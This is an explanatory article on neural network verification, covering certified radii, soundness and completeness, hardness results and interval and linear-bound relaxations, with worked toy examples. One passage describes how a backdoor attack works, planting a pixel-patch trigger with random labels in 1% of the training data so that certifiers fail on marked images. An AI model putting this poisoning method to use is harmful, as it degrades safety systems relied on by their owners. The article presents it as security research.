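# The trade-off between guarantee and precision in neural network verification

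## What it means to certify an input region

Neural network verification tries to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tested. Most of the work concerns classifiers, especially image classifiers, and tries to prove that no small change to a particular picture will change the network's answer. A program that attempts such a proof is called a verifier. Computing an exact answer often takes too long, so most verifiers calculate bounds on the network's possible outputs. If the bounds are wider than the true range, the verifier can fail to prove a true claim, but if they leave out outputs the network can produce, it can accept a false claim and its results are no longer guaranteed.

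### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, returns one score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the list holds 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colour values each) and the classifier returns ten scores. A neural network computes these scores through layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. In much of the verification literature, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. These combinations account for much of the computation that exact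 verification requires.

The need for proofs became clear when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Such inputs are now called adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why they exist. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and someone can move each input by ε. Moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 1/255, one brightness step in an 8-bit image, the score shifts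 by about twelve times the average size of a weight, although no single input has visibly changed.

More than a decade later, the problem persists in much larger systems. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of the intensity range. In 38% of image pairs, a vision-language model then named the object the attackers had chosen, confirmed that it was there and denied that the object actually in the picture was present. The attackers had full access to the model's internals, so the 38% figure measures how fragile the model is, not how easy a real attack would be.

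### The region and the question

A proof needs an exact definition of "small change". The usual choice is a ball around one example x₀, which contains all inputs within distance ε of x₀. The distance is commonly measured in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number, so the ball is a box in which every pixel value may move by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its ball is round. In high dimensions these regions are very different. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 keeps it inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, but the Euclidean length of that change is about 1.74, more than fifty times the radius. A stated ε therefore means little without its norm. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based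 Certified Training*, use the customary ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Whether the prediction holds at an input depends on the margin, the score of the class predicted for x₀ minus the highest score of any other class. While the margin is positive the prediction stands. The verification problem is to decide whether

min m(x) > 0, over all x in the input region,

where m(x) is the margin at x. Only the sign of the minimum matters. If the smallest margin in the region is positive, every margin in it is, and the prediction is constant throughout. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, as Kaulen and colleagues recall, which in practice means that no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case.

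A verifier can give one of three answers. "Certified" means that it has proved that the minimum margin over the region is positive. "Refuted" means that it has found a counterexample, an input in the region with a margin of zero or less. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. The scoring rules of the field's annual contest suggest how researchers weigh these outcomes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for "unknown", but loses 150 for a wrong result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, because the organisers can check a violation by running the network on the input that the tool supplied, while a proof about infinitely many inputs can't be checked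 as quickly.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B. Class A always receives the score 1.2. Class B receives the sum of the two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The example is the point (0, 0), where both neurons output zero and A wins by 1.2. The margin is

m(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, a square in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −ε and ε.

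The margin is smallest where the sum of the two ReLU terms is largest, and four cases cover the square. If both neurons are off, the sum is 0. If only the first is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂. If only the second is on, it is x₁ − x₂. If both are on, it is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The sum is at most 2ε in every case and reaches 2ε at (ε, 0), so the minimum margin over the square is exactly 1.2 − 2ε. This minimum is positive when ε is below 0.6, negative when ε is above 0.6, and zero at 0.6, where the two classes tie.

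In the last case, either neuron can reach 2ε on its own, the first at the corner (ε, ε) and the second at (ε, −ε), but no single input brings both to 2ε. A method that ignores this dependence between the neurons will miss the cancellation and underestimate the margin.

### True radius, certified radius and attacks

The true radius of an example is the distance from it to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as measuring the distance from the example to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, so that a ball that does not reach the boundary is safe. For the small network, the true radius is 0.6. It is also 0.6 in the ℓ2 norm, because the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0), straight along one axis.

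A verifier issues a certificate for a region when it reports that the network's prediction is constant there. The certified radius is the largest distance up to which a particular verifier issues a certificate. For a given input, it depends on both the network and the verifier, whereas the true radius depends only on the network. A sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a counterexample, so its certified radius cannot exceed the true radius. For the example at (0, 0), the certified radius of any sound verifier is at most 0.6, and the gap below 0.6 measures the verifier's lack of precision.

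A certified radius can thus be small either because the boundary is close or because the verifier's bounds are poor. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A network may be hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is trivial to certify even when the distance to its boundary is tiny, because that distance has a simple formula.

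Verifiers often work at one fixed ε, but a binary search over ε can estimate the radius. For the small network, an ideal verifier would certify ε = 0.5, refute 0.75, refute 0.625 and certify 0.5625. Each result halves the interval that contains the true radius, and after seven results the radius must lie between about 0.594 and 0.602. If the verifier sometimes returns "unknown", the same search yields only a certified radius, which may be smaller than the true one.

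Counterexamples set an upper limit on what can be certified, and the standard way to look for them is an attack by projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applies PGD to ℓ∞ balls. The attack starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly moves every input number by a fixed step in the direction that increases the network's error. After each step, it moves any number that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value. The search is usually repeated from several starting points.

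A counterexample from PGD proves the claim false, but the claim may still be false if PGD finds none. In the small network with ε = 1, the claim is false because the margin at (1, 0) is −0.8. But if PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.2), both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so it never moves. The same happens from a quarter of the square. Restarting from other random points soon solves the problem here, but nobody knows how many restarts a large network would need. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five examples, and the final error values were closely bunched with no outliers, which is good evidence that the search is consistent. They accepted that isolated worse points might still exist. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to contain 206 such counterexamples, which the attacks it used fail to find.

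### Certified accuracy

Researchers describe a whole network by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a fixed ε. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and of those, the verifier certifies 600, an attack succeeds on 200, and 100 remain unsettled. The certified accuracy is 60%, but the true share of correct and stable predictions could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, because some or all of the unsettled images may be stable. Images that the network labels wrongly do not count, even if the verifier certifies them.

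Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on what the network achieves. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the set of certified inputs depends on how tight the verifier's bound is. It also depends on the time limit, since Kaulen and colleagues allowed their verifier 1,000 seconds per image and counted an image that needed longer as a failure. Accuracy under attack, by contrast, is an upper limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that their best CIFAR-10 network kept 73.71% accuracy under a battery of four attacks at ε = 8/255. The network's true robust accuracy is no higher than that, but these attacks cannot establish how much lower it might be.

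### A constant prediction need not be correct

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the point (0, 0) in the small network really belongs to class B, the network is wrong there, and a certificate for ε = 0.5 proves only that it makes the same prediction across the whole square. Brau and colleagues make this distinction and note that certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the network is in use. Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, because it is measured on a test set with known labels, but a certificate for a new, unlabelled input doesn't show that the prediction is right.

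A ball around a correctly classified example may also contain inputs that people would label differently. Suppose human judges place the border between A and B at x₁ = 0.4. The certificate for ε = 0.5 is still valid, but the network is wrong on every input in the square with x₁ above 0.4. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens with real, mathematically correct certificates. They tested a network for MNIST handwritten digits with a proved accuracy of at least 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, that radius lets black pixels rise to 0.4 and white ones sink to 0.6, which leaves little of the original contrast. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within this limit, trying to turn each into another digit. For 88% of them, at least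 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The network's label matched the judges' on 12%. On 100 images from an automated procedure, the network gave the original label to 96%, and its label matched the judges' on 63%.

A radius of 0.4 is extreme, but the problem also occurs at 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their network misclassified under attack, and judged that 727 no longer matched their original label. They estimated that people would classify about 90% of the full attacked set correctly. The study was small, with three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 as the only judges. Even so, it suggests that 100% certified accuracy at this radius would be a fault, because the network would have to keep answering "horse" for images in which people no longer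 see a horse.

Refutations need the same caution. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) inspected counterexamples that a leading verifier had found at ε = 0.03 and asked whether a human would consider the network's new answer a mistake. For one MNIST network, their counts imply that the new answer was defensible in 79 of 695 counterexamples, or about 11% (the paper prints 12.86%). For one CIFAR-10 network, the share was about 6%. Some of the original digits were already ambiguous, such as a 0 that could pass for a 6, so two labels would be reasonable even within a very small ball around them.

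Choosing ε more carefully helps only up to a point. Tramèr and colleagues compare ε with the smallest change to an example that would make people label it differently. If ε is larger than that change, a network that gives the same prediction throughout the ball must be wrong somewhere in it. With a smaller ε, there are usually harmless changes that the certificate does not cover, such as a slight shift in overall brightness. A distance under which every input is closer to inputs with the same human label than to inputs with a different one would avoid this problem. However, they prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. People therefore choose the norm and the radius by assumption, and no proof about the network can show whether those assumptions are right.

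## Soundness, completeness and tightness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a region that contains a counterexample, which would be a false certificate. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every region where the prediction never changes. Answering "unknown" for such a region is a missed certificate. Tightness describes how close a computed bound comes to the true value.

### Limiting cases

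*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines soundness and completeness for a verifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if the claim holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the claim holds. Either condition alone can easily be met by a program that gives no information about the network. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never certifies a false claim, and one that always answers "true" is complete because it never misses a true claim.

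An attack can also serve as a verifier if a program runs PGD and answers "certified" whenever PGD finds no counterexample. Szász and colleagues point out that such a program is complete. A true claim has no counterexamples, so the program certifies it. But the program is unsound, because it also certifies every false claim whose counterexamples PGD misses. This happens with the small network with ε = 1 if PGD starts where the gradient is zero.

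Most verifiers compute a number b as a lower bound on the minimum margin M, and certify the region if b is positive. A verifier is sound if b never exceeds M, and complete if b is positive whenever M is. The bound is tighter the closer b is to M. For the small network, M is 1.2 − 2ε. A cruder calculation takes the largest output of each neuron separately, 2ε each, and gives b = 1.2 − 4ε. At ε = 0.25, b is 0.2 and M is 0.7, so the bound is loose but still enough to certify the region. At ε = 0.4, b is −0.4 and M is 0.4, so the verifier fails to certify the region even though M is positive. The verifier is conservative, with a certified radius of 0.3, half the true radius.

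A close estimate can still be unsound. The small network's exact radius is 0.6, so an estimate of 0.61 is less than 2% off but is too large to be a valid guarantee. An estimate of 0.3 is valid even though it is 50% off. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a real example, the CLEVER score, which came close to exact radii on small networks but does not provide a guarantee.

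### Differences in usage

Authors use these words in different ways. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presents an early exact verifier for ReLU networks, calls a method sound if both its positive and its negative answers are right, and complete if it can always reach one or the other. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the verifier PyRAT call it complete for ReLU networks because it "will always give a true or false result given enough time". The contest stops every run at a time limit, so even a complete verifier can end with "unknown" there.

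Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it supplies a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. Their definition concerns false claims, whereas the one used by Szász and colleagues concerns true ones. The difference matters little for a program that always finishes and finds every counterexample that exists, because the network must be robust if the program finds none.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, apply the words to a radius R. The radius is sound if the network gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius R, and complete if every larger ball contains a differently classified input. A radius with both properties is the true radius. They sort certification mechanisms by what each one claims:

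- Exact mechanisms return radii that are sound and complete. Their example is a linear classifier with two classes, which predicts by the sign of w·x + b and has the true ℓ2 radius |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (3, 4) scores 20, the weight vector has length 5, and the radius is 4.
- Conservative mechanisms return radii that are sound but may be too short. These include the methods that pass bounds through the network layer by layer.
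- Approximate mechanisms use random sampling and either abstain or return a radius that is sound with a stated high probability.

The classification assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding can make even an "exact" radius larger than the true one, and Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small constant does not reliably fix this.

### Limits on the true radius from both sides

For a sound method, three distances always stand in the same order:

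certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ distance found by an attack.

The left inequality is the soundness condition. The right one holds because a successful attack finds a differently classified input, and the nearest such input cannot be further away.

The certified radius and the distance at which an attack succeeds are often far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the distance reached by PGD was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. Either a poor attack or a loose bound could produce this gap, and an exact verifier can distinguish them only on small networks. On such networks, Weng and colleagues found that the exact radius, computed with Reluplex, was two to three times the radius certified by their fast bounds. The bounds were therefore loose, but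 their methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

A certified radius can be too large if the verifier is unsound in practice because of rounding, programming errors or, for probabilistic certificates, chance. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to expose bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 contest. Comparing the certified radius with an attack's distance is also invalid if the attack and the verifier use different norms, or if the attack runs on a different implementation of the network. If an attack reports a distance below the certified radius, at least one of the two results is wrong. Running the network on the attack's input and measuring the distance again will usually show which.

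### Why soundness, completeness and speed conflict

Katz and colleagues connected verification to 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so if a method could solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly could be solved in polynomial time too. The classes P and NP would then be equal, but researchers generally assume that they differ.

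The argument begins by turning a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses and inputs of exactly 0 or 1, it reaches n only when the inputs satisfy the whole formula.

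The construction needs an extra component that excludes inputs between 0 and 1. Without it, setting every input to ½ would make the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network would count every clause as satisfied, whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the component in the original proof did not exclude these values. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues corrected the error in a slightly different way in a later version, and the theorem still holds. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and a single output.

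Suppose a verifier has to prove that no permitted input brings the output to n. A complete verifier certifies this claim whenever the formula has no solution, and a sound one certifies it only then. A verifier that is both therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. If it always finished in polynomial time, it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks. An attack used as a verifier gives up soundness, verifiers that rely on loose bounds give up completeness, and exact verifiers such as Reluplex give up speed.

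Verification is slow because the ReLUs can have many on/off patterns. Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and the verifier can check the claim by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange note that verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because that also limits the number of patterns.

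### Approximate answers are hard too

Weng and colleagues measure a verifier's precision by the ratio of the true radius to the certified radius, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a ratio as low as (1 − o(1)) ln n for the ℓ1 norm, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. Under the same assumption, this rules out a fast verifier whose certified radius is always at least a fixed fraction, such as half, of the true one. The theorem is asymptotic, so it sets no limit for a network of a particular size, but for a sense of scale, ln 10,000 is about 9.2.

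The proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input that starts at 0, and moving it close to 1 selects the set. The network's output turns positive only when the selected sets cover every element. Because the ℓ1 distance adds up all the changes, the distance to the nearest counterexample is roughly the size of the smallest cover, which earlier work had shown is hard to approximate. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is about the same whether one set is selected or all of them, so the construction does not carry over to the norm most common for images.

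Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. For networks with few inputs, a brute-force method can list all the regions on which the network is linear, in time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this takes about 10¹⁰ steps for five inputs and 10²⁰ for ten. Froese and colleagues showed that no method can do essentially better in the worst case if 3-SAT requires exponential time, another common assumption.

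### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex still proved several of the properties, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. But Weng and colleagues report that verifying a single data point on a network of this size could take a few hours.

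*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard after a little random noise is added to the weights, so the difficulty does not depend only on exact coincidences among the weights, which trained networks would rarely contain. The proof takes networks built from 3-SAT formulas with m clauses, whose weights lie between −1 and 1, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and constant. Before the noise is added, each network's largest output is at least m/60 above or below the threshold in the claim being verified. The combined effect of the noise grows more slowly with m than this gap does, so the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

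It follows that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every such starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. But an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Experiments are still needed to find out how hard they are.

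### What a shorter radius costs

The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, whatever the norm. The small network has two inputs, so if a verifier certifies half the true radius, the certified square covers a quarter of the stable square. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a radius 1% too short encloses 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the stable ball's volume, and half the radius encloses about 10⁻²³⁶ of it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius 1% too short encloses only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume.

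The certified share of the ball's volume suits few practical questions, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random from the ball. The usual assumption is that the attacker can change an image by at most some distance and will pick the worst direction. If the certified radius is 0.099 instead of 0.1, the certificate still rules out a successful attack by anyone limited to 0.099, and the loss matters only for attackers whose limit is between 0.099 and 0.1. Almost any imprecision makes the certified share tiny, mostly because a high-dimensional ball has nearly all its volume just beneath the surface. Volume would matter more if the concern were random noise spread evenly over the ball, though even then an input outside the certified region may still be classified correctly.

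Certified accuracy is a more useful measure of the loss. Suppose the true radii of a set of correctly classified test images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. Half the images are then stable at ε. A verifier that loses 1% of every radius certifies 49.5% of the images, one that loses a third certifies 25%, and one that loses half certifies none. Small losses of radius therefore remove few certificates in this setting, but the factors of two or three that Weng and colleagues measured could remove them all.

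### The costs of the two errors

A false certificate is dangerous because a system that relies on it acts on the prediction without a further check, and nothing signals that the guarantee has failed. When a verifier misses a certificate, it returns "unknown", so someone can run a slower verifier or inspect the case. The contest's heavy penalty for wrong results reflects this difference, because guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time. Kaulen and colleagues note in their contest report that the penalty has increased since 2022.

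Missed certificates can still be expensive when a system certifies its predictions while in use, because it abstains whenever the verifier cannot certify a prediction and passes the input to a fallback such as a human reviewer. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) calculate the average cost per input as the cost of the network plus the abstention rate times the cost of the fallback. They estimate that a human takes about a thousand times as long as the network to classify an input. At that ratio, abstaining on 12% of inputs makes the average input take about 120 times as long as running the network alone.

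An attacker can raise the abstention rate. Lorenz and colleagues did so by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular mark in the input sets off. Their mark was a 4 × 4 pixel white patch in the upper left corner. In the indirect version of the attack, the attacker only adds images to the training data. These images carry the patch and random labels, and their number equals 1% of the original set. The network cannot learn a stable answer for marked images, so its margins on them become small and the verifier fails to certify them. The network behaves as before on ordinary images, so the owner notices nothing during testing.

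The table below gives the share of MNIST predictions certified at ε = 0.02 before and after this attack. Adversarial training uses attacked examples, and provable training uses a verifier's bounds.

| Training method | Ordinary images, before → after | Marked images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.5% → 86.6% | 88.3% → 15.6% |
| Adversarial | 92.1% → 91.5% | 92.3% → 15.7% |
| Provable | 97.3% → 97.2% | 97.2% → 33.8% |

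For the normally trained network, abstentions on marked images rise from about 12% to 84%. If the fallback costs a thousand times as much as the network, this multiplies the average cost by seven. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since a separate test of poisoning rates gave a certified share of 3.5% instead of 15.6% for the same setting. On German traffic signs, with provable training and ε = 0.005, the certified share of marked images fell from 83.0% to 40.8%.

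With provable training at ε = 0.05, the indirect attack only reduced the certified share on MNIST from 94.8% to 93.6%. But accuracy on marked images, averaged over the provably trained networks, was only 8.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits, so many of the remaining certificates must be for stable but wrong predictions.

In the direct version, the attacker controls training and can penalise the network whenever the verifier's bounds would certify a marked image. One network trained this way still classified 98.6% of marked images correctly, but the verifier certified none of them at ε = 0.05, a fall of 95 percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues mention the 95-point fall alongside 1% poisoning in their abstract, but their tables give it for the direct attack.

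These results do not distinguish missed certificates from justified refusals. Random labels make the network itself less stable near marked images, so some of the uncertified claims may be false. The effect on the owner is the same, because the system abstains either way. The researchers describe a car that hands control back to its driver at every sign carrying a certain sticker, and an app store whose reviewers must check large numbers of marked programs by hand.

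Three existing backdoor defences had little effect. Two of them look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one class or strongly raises some of the scores, and this backdoor does neither. Removing 75% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6% to 38.0%, far below the 90.8% for ordinary images. Lorenz and colleagues therefore advise designing the fallback to handle the system's full load, because the abstention rate on ordinary test data does not limit how often an attacker can make the system abstain.

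## How relaxed bounds shrink the certified region

Many conservative verifiers miss certificates because they work with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. If the margin is positive everywhere the constraints allow, it is positive for the network too, and the certificate is valid. If the margin is negative somewhere, the verifier cannot determine whether any real input produces that value, so it returns "unknown". As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, soundness comes from containment, and tightness depends on how little extra volume the relaxation adds.

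### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest relaxation. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b before its ReLU, and each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

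lower limit = b + Σ wⱼlⱼ (over positive weights) + Σ wⱼuⱼ (over negative weights).

The upper limit swaps lⱼ and uⱼ. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes the next step, which is to apply the ReLU to both limits. This is valid because the ReLU's output never falls as its input rises. The results are the input limits for the next layer.

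In the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2ε. The two upper limits add up to 4ε, which gives the bound of 1.2 − 4ε and the certified radius of 0.3 from the previous section. Each neuron's limits are exact, and all the loss comes from adding the upper limits, because no input brings both neurons to 2ε at once.

Intervals can lose precision even where the network is linear. Suppose each layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, with added constants large enough to keep every ReLU on. Two such layers together give 2a and 2b plus constants, so the true range doubles in width every two layers. The computed interval doubles in width at every layer, because interval arithmetic treats each layer's two inputs as independent. After 20 layers, the true range is 2¹⁰ times its original width and the interval is 2²⁰ times,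 so the interval is 1,024 times too wide. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies verification to networks for data transmission, notes that interval bounds often become vacuous on deep networks, meaning too wide to prove anything.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps the relation between each neuron's input and its output. Let z be the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, y = ReLU(z) the output, and l and u the limits on z. If l is at least 0, then y = z throughout the region. If u is at most 0, then y = 0. Neither case needs a relaxation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and its graph bends at zero. The triangle relaxation, which Salman and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Ruediger Ehlers, replaces this bent line with the triangle around it:

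y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last condition keeps the output on or below the straight line between the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) The triangle overestimates the output most at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but it allows values up to −lu/(u − l).

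Both neurons in the small network have l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line is y ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding the two lines gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2ε = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The triangle raises the certified radius to 0.4. It does better than the intervals because it bounds each neuron's output in terms of its input, which lets x₂ cancel. The radius is still below 0.6 because the upper lines leave slack above each bend. At the input (ε, 0), for example, both neurons output ε, but the upper lines allow 1.5ε each.

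With a triangle at every unstable neuron, finding the smallest margin is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Solvers can handle one such program efficiently. But the triangles depend on l and u, and finding the tightest limits takes two more linear programs per neuron. Since practical networks can have millions of neurons, most verifiers use methods that need less computation.

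### Linear bounds in CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, avoid linear programs by keeping only one upper and one lower line for each neuron. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line has the form y ≥ αz, and any α between 0 and 1 is valid. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule, which minimizes the area between the lines by using y ≥ 0 if |l| is at least u and y ≥ z otherwise. Earlier methods, including the fast bounds of Weng and colleagues, made the lower line parallel to the upper one, which is usually looser.

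The calculation runs backwards from the margin to the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. Either replacement can only make the sum smaller.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
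4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin in the region. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a replaces the sum of absolute values.

In the small network, the margin is 1.2 − y₁ − y₂. Both outputs have negative weights, so the method substitutes both upper lines and gets 1.2 − 2ε − x₁, whose minimum is 1.2 − 3ε. The certified radius is 0.4, the same as with the full triangles, because the lower lines don't affect the minimum here.

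One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading verifier. But the method also needs limits l and u for every hidden neuron, and getting the tightest limits this framework allows takes a backward pass for each one. The total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman and colleagues point out. In return, the method loses no precision at linear steps. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which uses such bounds to explain network predictions, notes that they add no error when a network only composes linear functions, so they are exact on the 20-layer example above.

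Choosing the lower line by area does not always give the best bound. Suppose a margin includes +ReLU(z), with z between −1 and 3 and no other term that depends on z. The true minimum of this term is 0, which plain intervals find. The rule picks y ≥ z because u is larger than |l|, and this gives a looser bound of −1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues guard against such cases by also computing the interval limits at each neuron and keeping the better result. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts each α by gradient steps to raise the final bound, and in this example it would move α to 0. Every α between 0 and 1 is valid, so stopping the search early makes the bound looser but never unsound. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of neural controllers, reports that the resulting bounds are competitive with those from linear programming. The verifier α,β-CROWN is still based on this technique. Its developers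 told Ladner and colleagues, in a description for the 2026 contest, that it optimises the limits on hidden layers jointly with the final bound.

### How early losses compound

An overestimate in one layer widens the limits l and u in the next. Wider limits make that layer's triangles larger. They can also make a stable neuron look unstable, so the verifier relaxes a neuron it could have treated exactly.

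A third neuron added to the small network shows the effect. Let

r = ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − 0.6),

and subtract r from the margin. For every input, y₁ + y₂ − x₁ equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it never exceeds ε. The new neuron is therefore off throughout the square for every ε up to 0.6, and the true radius is still 0.6.

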